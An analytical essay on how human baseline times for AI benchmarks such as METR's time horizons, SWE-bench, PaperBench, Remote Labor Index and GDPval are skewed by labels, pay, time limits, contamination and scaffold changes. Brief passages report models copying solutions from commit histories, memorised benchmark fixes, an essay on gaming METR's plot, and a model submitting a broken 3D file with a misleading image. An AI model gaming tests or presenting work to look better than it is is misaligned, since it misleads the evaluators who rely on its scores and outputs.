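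Brand and Denain warn that six tasks are about 1% of the benchmark and that METR doesn't specify how well its engineers knew the projects. If the engineers were new to the code, their times don't measure what the labels estimate. An issue can take 84 minutes for someone who first has to learn the code and 15 minutes for someone who learned it that morning. METR's check therefore shows that the labels are a poor substitute for a newcomer's time, especially on the easiest tasks, but not that the annotators judged badly.

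This distorts comparisons between weak and strong models. A weak model solves mainly the easiest issues, so its time horizon depends on the labels that are far too short for a newcomer, while a strong model's horizon depends more on the longer tasks, where the labels are about right. Claude 3 Opus, the weakest of the six models that Kwa and colleagues compared, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified. The strongest, o1, had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes, respectively. o1's horizon was 6 times as long as Claude 3 Opus's on METR's tasks and 62 times as long on SWE-bench Verified.

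The labels would produce a discrepancy in the direction observed, but they may not explain all of it, since the tasks differed too. They also make progress look faster. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

Evaluators can't easily fix the labels by replacing 3.9 minutes with 33. The shortest range would then have a slightly longer human time than the next range, which METR represents as 30 minutes. The labels in that range are presumably too short as well, but METR didn't time anyone on those tasks, which make up half of the benchmark.

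OpenAI has since abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. For example, some tests required a specific function name that wasn't in the issue. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, compared with the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025. A label of "under 15 minutes" means little for such a task, because a competent engineer could write a good fix in that time and still fail the tests.

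OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. By July it had audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It then withdrew the recommendation. Meanwhile, top scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months (Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026).

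### Instructions, forgotten basics and file names

Even a task that needs no knowledge of a codebase is unfamiliar at first. In METR's recordings, reading the instructions and submitting the answer took 25% to 75% of the time on short tasks. A stored time of ten minutes would therefore include only 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of actual work. If a model takes one minute, its speedup is 10 relative to the stored time, but only 2.5 to 7.5 relative to someone who already knows what to do and where to put the answer.

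Only part of this overhead should be subtracted. People also have to read written instructions in ordinary work, and a model is faster at reading them. Working out the submission procedure is only necessary because of the test. METR's figure combines the two, so nobody can remove only the time spent on the submission procedure from the published times. The problem mostly affects short tasks, since instructions don't get much longer when the work does.

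The participants also spent over a quarter of their time relearning things they had presumably once known, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one address to another). Someone who had set it up the week before would have been faster, even with the same training and no inside knowledge of the task. People are often out of practice when a benchmark's tasks vary widely, whereas most jobs involve the same kinds of work repeatedly. One remedy is to let participants prepare before timing starts, as TasteVal did with its paid reading time.

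A METR test shows how much people rely on small cues such as file names. One HCAST task asks for a fact from a report stored in a set of folders: "According to the AR report, how many tasks did the best-performing agent complete?" METR made a harder version in which the question no longer named the report, the folders had random numbers for names, and the files had names like "final" or "my_file". The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, and o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%.

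The model did better because the original wording misled it. It often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and then guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely and found the document more often. People presumably used the file names to decide where to look, and had to open many more files once the names were gone.

A time horizon relies on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. With a 39-minute horizon and β = 1, o1 should have succeeded 62% of the time on the original and 42% on the harder version, but it did 16 percentage points better on the harder version. This is a single task, and the improvement may be partly luck. METR did about a hundred runs in total, and if it split them evenly, the improvement is only about 1.6 standard errors. Still, an apparently cosmetic change more than doubled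 the human time, which is a warning for anyone who revises a benchmark.

### When the model has seen the task before

A model can be familiar with a task too. If a benchmark is public, its tasks and solutions may enter the training data of models built after the evaluator timed the human participants. The evaluator is then comparing people who were new to the problem with a model that may have been trained on the solution. Comparing two models against the same baseline doesn't cancel this error, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the tasks.

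When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the material. Its 2026 audit tested what models remembered. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the original fix, and let it question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's ID.

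Models can recall some of the context that a maintainer has. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a new setting called edit_only, which the issue didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. A Django maintainer might know that, but most engineers with a few hours in the codebase wouldn't, and the human time estimate is for engineers of that kind.

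Brand and Denain expected this sort of familiarity. Django accounts for nearly half of the benchmark, five projects account for over 80%, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. They caution that models may do worse on private code of similar complexity. Ganhotra cites a 2024 paper by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that measured the effect on two older sets of short programming problems. It found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to the models' training data.

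Even a modest amount of memorisation can raise a model's measured time horizon considerably. A model with a true horizon of one hour succeeds on 20% of four-hour tasks if β = 1. If it has memorised a fifth of those tasks and succeeds on 20% of the rest, its success rate rises to 36%. An estimate based on the four-hour tasks alone would then put its horizon at 2 hours 15 minutes.

METR keeps most of its tasks private to make this less likely. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from late 2025, argues that companies could train for the tasks without having them, because the HCAST paper describes what each one is about. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the time horizons of the best 2025 models. Many tasks of about that length involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering. Training on similar exercises could noticeably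 raise a model's horizon by helping it get one or two more tasks right. The essay doesn't accuse any company of doing this deliberately, since companies want their models to have these skills anyway.

In the comments, one of the METR paper's authors disagreed with some of the essay's claims but agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was a major reason for caution. METR wrote in a January 2026 note that developers can turn any task a program can grade into a training exercise, and that they train their models extensively on such exercises, so it is hard to build an automatically graded benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world performance at all.

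Practice on similar tasks differs from memorising answers, because a memorised fix doesn't help with the next bug. METR's human participants had about five years of practice, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them. Practice is a problem only if the model's improvement is confined to the kinds of exercise in the benchmark. Evaluators can get some idea of whether a model has practised or memorised by testing it on recent private work, as METR did with its own repository.

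A new public benchmark offers much weaker protection. In February 2026, OpenAI found only rare and milder signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and none of the models it tested could reproduce a complete fix. By April, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI was publishing its own score on the benchmark with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after it caught models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories (the stored records of past changes to the code) rather than recalling them.

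## Pay, time limits and abandoned attempts

A skilled programmer who knows the codebase can still produce a misleading time by rushing, working slowly or leaving halfway through. Their behaviour depends partly on what the evaluator pays for and how long the session lasts. Both also affect which attempts succeed, and METR counts only successful attempts towards the human time on its HCAST tasks.

### What METR's bonuses encouraged

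METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, on top of the bonuses for success and speed. Kwa and colleagues say the scheme was meant to produce successful attempts, but they acknowledge that it also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early, and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

Suppose that success on any task pays a bonus of $200. A contractor has spent two hours on a hard task and thinks that four more hours would give a 40% chance of success. The expected bonus for continuing is $80, or $20 an hour. A new task with an 80% chance of success in two hours has an expected bonus of $160, or $80 an hour. The contractor sensibly switches, and the evaluator records a failed two-hour attempt, even though the contractor might have completed the task in six hours.

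Both bonuses tend to shorten the stored time. A reward for beating other participants discourages people from double-checking their work, and early exits remove attempts that would have been slow. This makes I and L negative in the equation for the stored time, which puts the AI at a disadvantage. Hourly pay has the opposite effect, and Witkin relies on it to argue that METR's times are too long. Kwa and colleagues don't separate these influences, so even the sign of I is uncertain. Pay can also change who takes part, as METR found when it cut the hourly rate in its later study of software developers.

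METR also encouraged participants to give up on tasks they might not complete in a reasonable time. Reviewers of the attempts saw that people sometimes gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities.

All this makes the participants look unreliable. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for people in the same way as for models and got about 1.5 hours. They had expected about eight, because a natural interpretation of the measure is that someone given x hours should have a horizon of x hours. They note that 1.5 hours, taken at face value, would put the best models less than seven months from surpassing humans. The paper's 110-minute horizon for o3 is already longer. But they consider the human figure artificially low, because many of the failures seemed to result from the pay scheme.

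### Whether money improves performance

Evaluators could correct for incentives if they knew how much pay changes people's performance. For more than a decade, *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) provided a prominent estimate. It pooled 46 samples, with 2,008 people in all, from experiments that randomly assigned people to take an intelligence test with or without a material reward. It reported that rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 IQ points.

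The authors retracted the article in May 2025. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) explains that one of the pooled studies was by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist whom a federal investigation had found guilty of fabricating results in other work. After a journal retracted that study, Duckworth and two co-authors repeated their analysis without it. All four of their tests now showed strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect more often than studies that don't.

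Warne (2025), in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ*, reports that Breuning's study had supplied almost a quarter of the data. Removing it reduced the effect from 0.64 to 0.47, and adjusting for publication bias reduced it to 0.16, or 2.4 IQ points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Warne, whose complaint led to the retraction, is chief scientist at a company that sells an IQ test and so has an interest in showing that motivation matters little. But these numbers come from the retraction notice.

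Newer experiments also find small effects or none. *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort* tested 99 adults with and without a reward. The reward raised their reported effort but had no statistically significant effect on their scores. In *Is trying harder enough?*, 500 adults took a short spatial reasoning test twice. Before the second round, a random half learned that they would earn £2 if they improved by at least one question. They reported higher intended effort than the other half, but the extra effort had no detectable effect on their scores.

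The same study suggests that asking participants whether they tried hard may mislead evaluators. Among 393 other adults, the effort people reported after a test correlated with their scores (0.24), but the effort they had promised beforehand hardly did (0.03). People seem to infer how hard they tried from how well they think they did.

School students can respond more strongly to pay. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, offered money to students in two American and four Shanghai high schools. The offer raised scores substantially only in the American schools. A working paper on the same experiment, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017), gives the details for the American schools and the first three in Shanghai. Students had 25 minutes for 25 mathematics questions from PISA, the international comparison of 15-year-olds. Just before the test, American students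 in the paid group received $25 in one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose a dollar for each wrong or blank answer. They had no time to study, so any improvement had to come from effort during the test.

The American students gained about 1.4 to 1.6 questions, or 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations. They attempted more questions, especially near the end of the test, and got more of them right. Gneezy and colleagues estimate that the same effort on the real 2012 PISA test would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in mathematics. Andreas Schleicher, a PISA official, told The Hechinger Report that he disagreed that the lack of payment distorts international comparisons.

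The Shanghai result shows why evaluators can't use a single correction factor for pay. Higher pay can't add much effort from people who already try hard, and nobody knows how hard METR's contractors were already trying. The experiments also measured test scores, whereas METR's participants worked for hours and could leave for a better-paid task. The extra questions that American students attempted late in the test are probably the closest parallel to METR's setting, because they reflect persistence.

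If a bonus sped up METR's participants by 0.2 standard deviations, successful attempts would become roughly 14% shorter, given the spread METR found in its participants' log times (0.78). People who leave early can distort the stored time much more.

### How a time limit shortens the human time

An attempt that ends before success is censored, meaning it shows only that the person would have needed more time than they spent. Someone who stops after eight hours without a solution might have needed nine or ninety hours.

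Suppose ten people with no time limit would finish a task in 1.2, 2.1, 3.1, 4.1, 5.3, 6.8, 8.8, 11.8, 16.9 and 31.1 hours. The geometric mean of these times is six hours. If the evaluator sets a limit of eight hours, only the first six people finish. If the evaluator then drops the four failures and takes the geometric mean of the rest, the human time is 3.2 hours.

Although the evaluator timed all six successes correctly, the stored time is only about half of what it should be. A model that needs 30 minutes would have a speedup of 6.4 instead of 12. The error would occur even if all ten were equally skilled, because the time limit would still remove attempts that were slow through bad luck.

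These ten times follow a log-normal distribution with a median of six hours and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithms. For any such distribution, the geometric mean of the successes is

m × exp(−s × φ(z)/Φ(z)), where z = ln(k/m)/s

- m is the median time that people would need without a limit.
- k is the time limit.
- s is the standard deviation of the log times.
- Φ(z) is the share of people who finish in time, from the standard normal distribution.
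- φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z.

With m = 6, k = 8 and s = 1, z is 0.288. About 61% of people finish, φ(z) is 0.383, and the ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is 0.624. The geometric mean of the successful times is 6 × exp(−0.624), or 3.2 hours. The term L in the equation for the stored time is therefore −0.62.

The error grows quickly as tasks get longer:

| Median without a limit | Share who finish in 8 hours | Geometric mean of successes | Too short by a factor of |
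|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 57 minutes | 1.05 |
| 2 hours | 92% | 1.7 hours | 1.2 |
| 6 hours | 61% | 3.2 hours | 1.9 |
| 12 hours | 34% | 4.1 hours | 2.9 |
| 24 hours | 14% | 4.8 hours | 5.0 |

A 24-hour task takes four times as long as a six-hour task, but the stored times differ by a factor of only 1.5. The geometric mean of the successful completion times can't exceed eight hours, however hard the task is.

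The size of the error also depends on the spread. With METR's figure of 0.78, which is probably too low, the six-hour task would have a stored time of 3.8 hours.

Censoring may also explain part of the gap between the human time horizon METR expected (eight hours) and the one it found (1.5 hours). If everyone worked for the full eight hours unless they finished sooner, half would complete a task with a median completion time of eight hours. With s = 1, the geometric mean of their times would be 3.6 hours, so the task would go into the suite as a 3.6-hour task. People's measured horizon would then be about 3.6 hours, even though nobody gave up early. On this rough calculation, the pay scheme and other causes of failure would account for only the remaining drop from 3.6 hours to 1.5.

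### Why METR left out the failures

Kwa and colleagues knew about this bias. They say they counted only successes because they would have needed many more attempts at every task to estimate how people's chance of success rises with the time they spend.

They also wanted to exclude failures that are weak evidence of how hard a task is for a model. Some participants lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because of an interruption or boredom.

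Counting every failure as a sign of difficulty can cause a much larger error in the opposite direction. Suppose four contractors try a task that takes a qualified person about an hour. Two succeed, after 50 and 72 minutes. The third leaves after ten minutes for a better-paid task, and the fourth, who doesn't know the field, submits a wrong guess after 20. The geometric mean of the successes is 60 minutes, which is about right. But an analyst who sees only that half succeeded within an eight-hour limit might conclude that the median person needs eight hours, eight times too long.

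A more careful analyst would use the times at which the two people stopped. Knowing that they would have needed more than 10 and 20 minutes would barely change an estimate based on two successes of around an hour. This method works well if people stop for reasons unrelated to how much longer they would have needed, such as a fixed time limit or a power cut. If they stop because they are stuck, the method makes the task look too easy. Someone who gives up after two hours would probably have needed longer than someone still making progress at that point, but the method treats the two alike.

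Analysts need to know why each attempt ended, which they can't learn from a success rate alone. Some of the attempts missing from METR's 286 successes weren't failures. METR discarded attempts for other reasons too, such as the use of AI tools that the rules didn't allow. METR based its estimates for tasks without a usable success partly on internal test runs that didn't follow the strict rules for participants.

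METR's second reason for leaving out failures has a weakness, because models give up early too. Kwa and colleagues categorized 32 failed runs by o1 and found that in half of them the model had abandoned the task too soon, either with a nonsensical answer or without checking its solution. The same was true of 8 of 31 failed runs by GPT-4, an earlier model. The models presumably didn't quit out of boredom or for better pay, but METR still counts their abandoned runs as failures while dropping the attempts that people abandon.

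Dropping failed human attempts also understates the models' time horizons, which rise by 28 to 47% when analysts count those failures as evidence that the tasks take longer.

### Judging models by people's reliability

The low human success rate can also support an argument that METR underestimates the models it tests. METR's participants succeeded less than half the time on tasks longer than about 1.5 hours, so on long tasks a 50% horizon requires models to succeed more often than people did. The essay on human-relative horizons discussed earlier therefore uses the participants' own success rate as the threshold.

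For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, this method gives a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. On METR's usual measure, the same model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The method finds the task length at which the fitted curve for the model's success rate crosses the one for people's. For Opus 4.5, the two curves fell at almost the same rate as tasks got longer, so they crossed only at a length far beyond that of any task METR had tested. The essay warns against taking the number literally.

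It then tests what would happen if better-motivated people were about twice as good, succeeding on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. The human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 would be only 36 minutes, but the projected date at which models overtake people at every task length would move by just a few months, to the end of 2026.

The essay makes a good point about reliability. If skilled people complete a certain kind of task a third of the time, a model that completes it 40% of the time is doing well, even though the task is beyond its 50% horizon. But the result for Opus 4.5 depends almost entirely on how often people would succeed on very long tasks, and METR's participants had a financial reason to abandon those tasks.

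An Epoch AI essay on why models with one-hour horizons hadn't automated more work considers a similar argument. It notes that METR's participants succeeded on nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of one-hour tasks, so people are unreliable too. But the essay gives this argument little weight, for the same reasons that METR left out the failures. It argues that real work often requires success rates of 95% or more, at which models' horizons are far shorter than at 50%. A better test of human reliability would be to pay people to keep working on long tasks until they finish.

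### When the time budget decides the winner

Time limits can determine whether people or models do better. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Each paper had a detailed marking scheme, and an attempt's score was the weighted share of the requirements it met.

For the human baseline, eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one worked on four of the papers. Each paper got three independent attempts. The participants worked part-time over four weeks and could use AI assistants. After the first week, Starace and colleagues graded the attempts and let only the best attempt at each paper continue. They compared the participants with OpenAI's o1, which ran for 36 hours.

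o1 was ahead at first. It wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score barely rose after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. On the three papers with longer human attempts, the people reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. A study with a limit of six hours would have concluded that o1 was better than machine learning PhDs, and a study with a limit of 48 hours would have concluded the opposite. Starace and colleagues point out that RE-Bench had shown the same pattern.

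How Starace and colleagues chose which attempts to continue also affects the comparison. The human score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average over three runs. The late human scores come from one person per paper, whom the researchers picked for doing well early on. Someone who spent a week reading carefully and would have done best by the fourth week had no chance to show it.

In the standard setup, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, either because it treated the work as finished or because it met a problem it couldn't solve. The researchers then removed the option to stop and told the models to work in small steps. Over all 20 papers, o1's average score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. The 36-hour run used this second setup, so if o1 had been free to stop, people would probably have overtaken it sooner.

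Much stronger models have replaced the December 2024 version of o1 used in the study, as well as o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, so these results are no reason to expect people to overtake a current model after 24 hours, or at all. The human scores can still be reused, but anyone who compares a new model with them has to choose a time budget. A model that scores 35% in two hours would easily beat the people's early scores but fall short of their 48-hour scores.

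### Eight hours by convention

RE-Bench avoids the problem of unfinished attempts by asking participants for the best score they can reach in a fixed eight hours. Its participants came from the same pool as HCAST's and had similar incentives, but they didn't have to reach a set threshold to complete the task, so even a poor attempt counts.

The human time of eight hours is a time limit, and nobody measured how long people needed to reach a given score. Some participants may have reached the average score, METR's pass mark for models, after five hours and spent the remaining three on small improvements. A model that reaches it in two hours would look four times as fast as people, but it would be only 2.5 times as fast as those participants.

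An RE-Bench task labeled as eight hours may also be easier than an HCAST task with the same label. If about half of the RE-Bench participants score above the average within eight hours, then eight hours is roughly the median time needed to reach that score. Under HCAST's rule, METR would have taken the geometric mean of the times of only those participants who reached it within the limit. If the times had a log standard deviation of 1, the task would be labeled as 3.6 hours instead of eight.

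If this matters in practice, models should do better on RE-Bench than their horizons predict. With β = 1, o3's 110-minute horizon implies a 19% success rate on eight-hour tasks, and Kwa and colleagues report 40%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was about an hour, had a success rate of 4%, below the predicted 11%. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, all in machine learning, so these results can't show whether eight hours is the right label.

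METR's pass mark is also strict, because a model that gets most of the way to the average human score counts as a failure. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit on all their tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours. They think this overstates what recent models can do, since it is easier to get half marks on most tasks than to match people half the time.

### Active and elapsed time

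A 48-hour limit can mean several things. PaperBench participants recorded their active working time on a timesheet, but the hours their machine spent running experiments unattended, such as overnight, also counted. Someone who worked for six hours and then left a program running for ten would have used 16 of the 48 hours.

Suppose a participant reaches a certain score after 48 recorded hours over four weeks, with half of those hours unattended. An AI system reaches the same score in 12 hours. The AI system is four times as fast by recorded hours, twice as fast by hours worked, and 56 times as fast by the calendar, since four weeks have 672 hours. An employer who pays by the hour would mostly care about the hours worked. Someone with a deadline would care about the calendar, although a full-time employee wouldn't have spread the work over four weeks.

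Counting unattended hours also makes the human time depend on the equipment. In four of the human attempts, participants used a more powerful chip than Starace and colleagues had planned, because the standard one wasn't available. The researchers say this may have let people work somewhat faster, but they expect little effect on the scores. The effect on the recorded time could be larger if most of the hours were spent waiting for experiments. On a chip twice as fast, the ten-hour overnight run would take five hours, and the human time for the same work would drop from 16 hours to 11.

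## What changes between collecting a baseline and reusing it

A human baseline that was accurate when an evaluator stored it can be misleading a year later. In the meantime, professionals get better tools, developers fix mistakes in the tasks, websites change, and each new model gets a different setup, often with a larger budget. The term D in the equation for the stored time covers changes to the tasks and to people's tools. The equation has no term for the model's setup because the setup affects the AI's result, not the human time, but a new setup can change the comparison just as much.

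### The tools people had

METR's task suite combines two kinds of human baseline. For HCAST, Kwa and colleagues excluded attempts in which participants used AI tools that the rules didn't allow. RE-Bench participants could use AI, but the paper came out in November 2024, so their tools dated from that year at the latest.

If AI tools helped the RE-Bench participants, their scores are too high for a claim about researchers who work without AI. The scores are probably too low for a claim about researchers today, who have much better tools. Kwa and colleagues don't estimate the size of the effect, so readers can't convert the scores into either baseline. The direction of the effect is also a little uncertain. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers, whereas more recent models seem to speed developers up. PaperBench has the same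 problem, since its participants could also use AI assistants.

A baseline of people using AI can go out of date within one generation of models. In METR's study of a fixed research task, people needed eight hours with an older model and about 4.4 hours with a newer one. If an AI system then reached the same result in two hours, an evaluator reusing the eight-hour baseline would report a 4x speedup, but the speedup over people with the newer model would be only 2.2x.

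### Revised tasks, old times

When METR released its larger task suite in January 2026, it revised 53 of the existing tasks. According to METR, 27 got only a new definition, 13 got only a new human time, and 13 got both. About two thirds of the 40 redefined tasks therefore kept their old human time. METR doesn't say whether anyone attempted the revised tasks again, or whether the 26 new human times came from new attempts, a review of old ones, or estimates.

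METR revised or removed tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring programs had errors, or a model could easily score well without doing the work. Whether the old human completion time still applies to a revised task depends on which problem METR fixed.

- **A loophole.** If only models exploited it, closing it makes no difference to an honest participant, and the old time is still good.
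- **A confusing description.** Suppose people took 60 minutes, including 20 minutes lost to a misunderstanding. With clearer wording they would need 40. Models will probably succeed more often too, and if the stored time stays at 60 minutes, they get credit for a longer task than the one they did.
- **A scoring error.** The faulty program may have rejected good human attempts or accepted bad ones. Because METR uses only successful attempts, the evaluator has to score the old human submissions again before trusting the stored time.

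Small edits can matter a lot, as METR found when vaguer file names more than doubled the human time for one task.

METR also added long tasks faster than it timed people on them, so its newer baseline relies less on measured times for the longest tasks. Six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite had measured times, compared with five of 31 in the new suite.

The time a task takes can change even if the task's text stays the same. One HCAST task, with a human time of one minute, asks for a simple fact from Wikipedia. It would take longer if an editor moved the fact to another article, and only a few seconds if a search engine started showing the answer above its results. Another task, which takes people eight hours, asks for custom code that makes a trading simulation run 30 times faster on a graphics chip. It would take less time if someone published a free library that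 included most of this code.

Evaluators can stop this drift by freezing the software and cutting off the internet. Every model then faces the same task as the original participants, which is necessary for ranking models. But the task would still take a person eight hours in the frozen test environment, while an engineer doing the same job at work would install the new library and might finish in an hour.

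### The same people against a better-equipped model

The software that turns a model into an agent, often called a scaffold, can also change between evaluations. In the same January update, METR switched from Vivaria, its own system for running agents, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect, it ran five models in both systems on the original tasks, with the original human times.

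| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | +5% |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | −7% |

Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different scores in the two systems, so chance may explain much of the difference for the other models. METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and software around them. On the new suite, the choice of system hardly mattered; o3's time horizon was 116 minutes in one and 119 in the other.

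According to its page of current results, METR now picks a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, and afterwards checks that the model had a large enough token budget (a limit on how much text it can process and write). This is sensible if the aim is to find out what a model can do, but nobody goes back to give the participants whose attempts are stored a better editor or more time.

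### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a much bigger example of a fixed human standard and a changing AI setup. It contains 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and browser games, each with a client's brief, input files and the work a professional delivered. Its main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects where human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

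Most of the human work predates the benchmark. The researchers hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and paid them an average of $41 per project for samples of past work. They also commissioned some projects and got permission to use others they found online. Most projects with a known completion date are from the previous five years. The paper doesn't give dates for individual projects or report whether the freelancers used AI, which some could easily have done in the later part of that period.

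The professionals reported how long their own work took, and nobody timed them. Times are available for 84% of the projects, with a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. Many are round numbers, and when a professional gave a range, the researchers used the midpoint. Costs are available for 95% of the projects, with a median of $200. Some are what a client paid, while others are the professional's estimate of a fair price for redoing the work.

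The automation rate doesn't use these times, so errors in them don't affect it. But its standard of quality can go out of date. Judges are instructed to treat the professional's work as the level that the original client accepted, and to excuse minor flaws in the AI's work if the human work has similar ones. If AI tools have since raised what clients expect of a freelancer, the old work is too easy to match. The choice of projects also reflects the AI of 2025. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because models could already do many such projects, so the automation rate is a poor estimate of how much of the whole freelance market AI can handle.

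The best agent in the original paper automated 2.5% of the projects. In a 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The human work was the same, but the agents had far more resources:

| | Original paper | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | 1 hour by default for agents that operated a desktop | Up to 24 hours |
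| Money per project | $2.34 on average, never more than $30 | Limit of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Checking | Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 told to check its own work | A second agent criticises the work until it is satisfied or the money runs out |

The newer agents also got more than 30 professional programs and, where a project needed it, a powerful graphics chip. The Center says the second agent improves results in practice. The Center gives no results for older models in the new setup, so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models and how much from better equipment. The three new models are easier to compare with each other, although Fable 5 had three times the budget of the other two because it costs more to run.

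The larger budgets are defensible because a limited setup can badly understate what a model could do on a real project. But they also change what the result means for a buyer. Fable 5's $150 limit is three quarters of the median project price, and on the cheapest projects, a run that used the whole budget would cost more than the freelancer did.

The scoring could also have changed. Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center built an AI judge and calibrated it on four earlier models, where the AI and human judges both put the overall automation rate at about 3%. On GPT-5.5, the rate was 17.9% according to the AI judge and 6.25% according to the human judges, and on Opus 4.8 it was 18.8% and 8.3%. If the Center had switched from human judges to the AI judge between model generations, the switch alone would have made the automation rate jump, even with the same human work.

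Human judges may also find their job harder as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues asked judges to spend no more than 20 minutes on a comparison, which was enough when the AI's files were often corrupt or obviously incomplete. The researchers expected judging to take longer once the errors became less obvious. In the update, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model of a redesigned bathroom along with an attractive picture of the room made with an image generator, and a judge who looked only at the picture would have missed the problem.

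The Center also tried to calculate time horizons from the freelancers' times, but the method didn't work. Models succeeded about as often on projects that took people a long time as on short ones, or slightly more often. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. More accurate human times might make the result a little clearer, but the Center attributes the poor fit to the many other things that affect whether a model succeeds.

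### OpenAI's comparison with professionals

OpenAI doesn't identify the historical metrics behind its claim that GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as experts on GDPval tasks. The most likely source is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark two months earlier.

In that paper, the experts who wrote the tasks also reported how long each one takes in real work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and several reviewers from the same occupation checked their figures and corrected errors. The times average 404 minutes (6.7 hours) over the 220 public tasks. Multiplying each time by the median American wage for the occupation gives an average cost of $361, which Patwardhan and colleagues think is probably too low for such experienced people.

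Elsewhere, the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which is 41% longer. This average seems to include reviewers' estimates as well as the authors' own. Evaluators who store estimated times can evidently get quite different averages for the same tasks, depending on whom they ask.

Patwardhan and colleagues describe the experts in their comparison as unaided. But when they explain the human times, they don't say when the experts did the original work or whether the experts used AI for it. If some of them did, the 404-minute figure already reflects some help from AI.

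The paper's simplest speedup divides the human time by the model's time and ignores quality. On this measure GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as an expert, which implies that it took about 4.5 minutes per task. The researchers then consider an expert who asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

- M is the model's time.
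- R is the time an expert needs to review the draft, 109 minutes on average.
- w is the model's win rate against the human work, which stands in for the chance that the draft is good enough.
- H is the human time without the model, 404 minutes.

For GPT-5, w is 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The speedup is 404/360 = 1.12. The researchers also calculated the result if the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough.

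| Model | Win rate | Speedup, model's time only | One draft, then redo by hand | Repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o has the highest simple speedup of the models, but using it would make the expert slower. It produces a draft in about a minute. The expert then spends nearly two hours reviewing each draft and usually rejects it.

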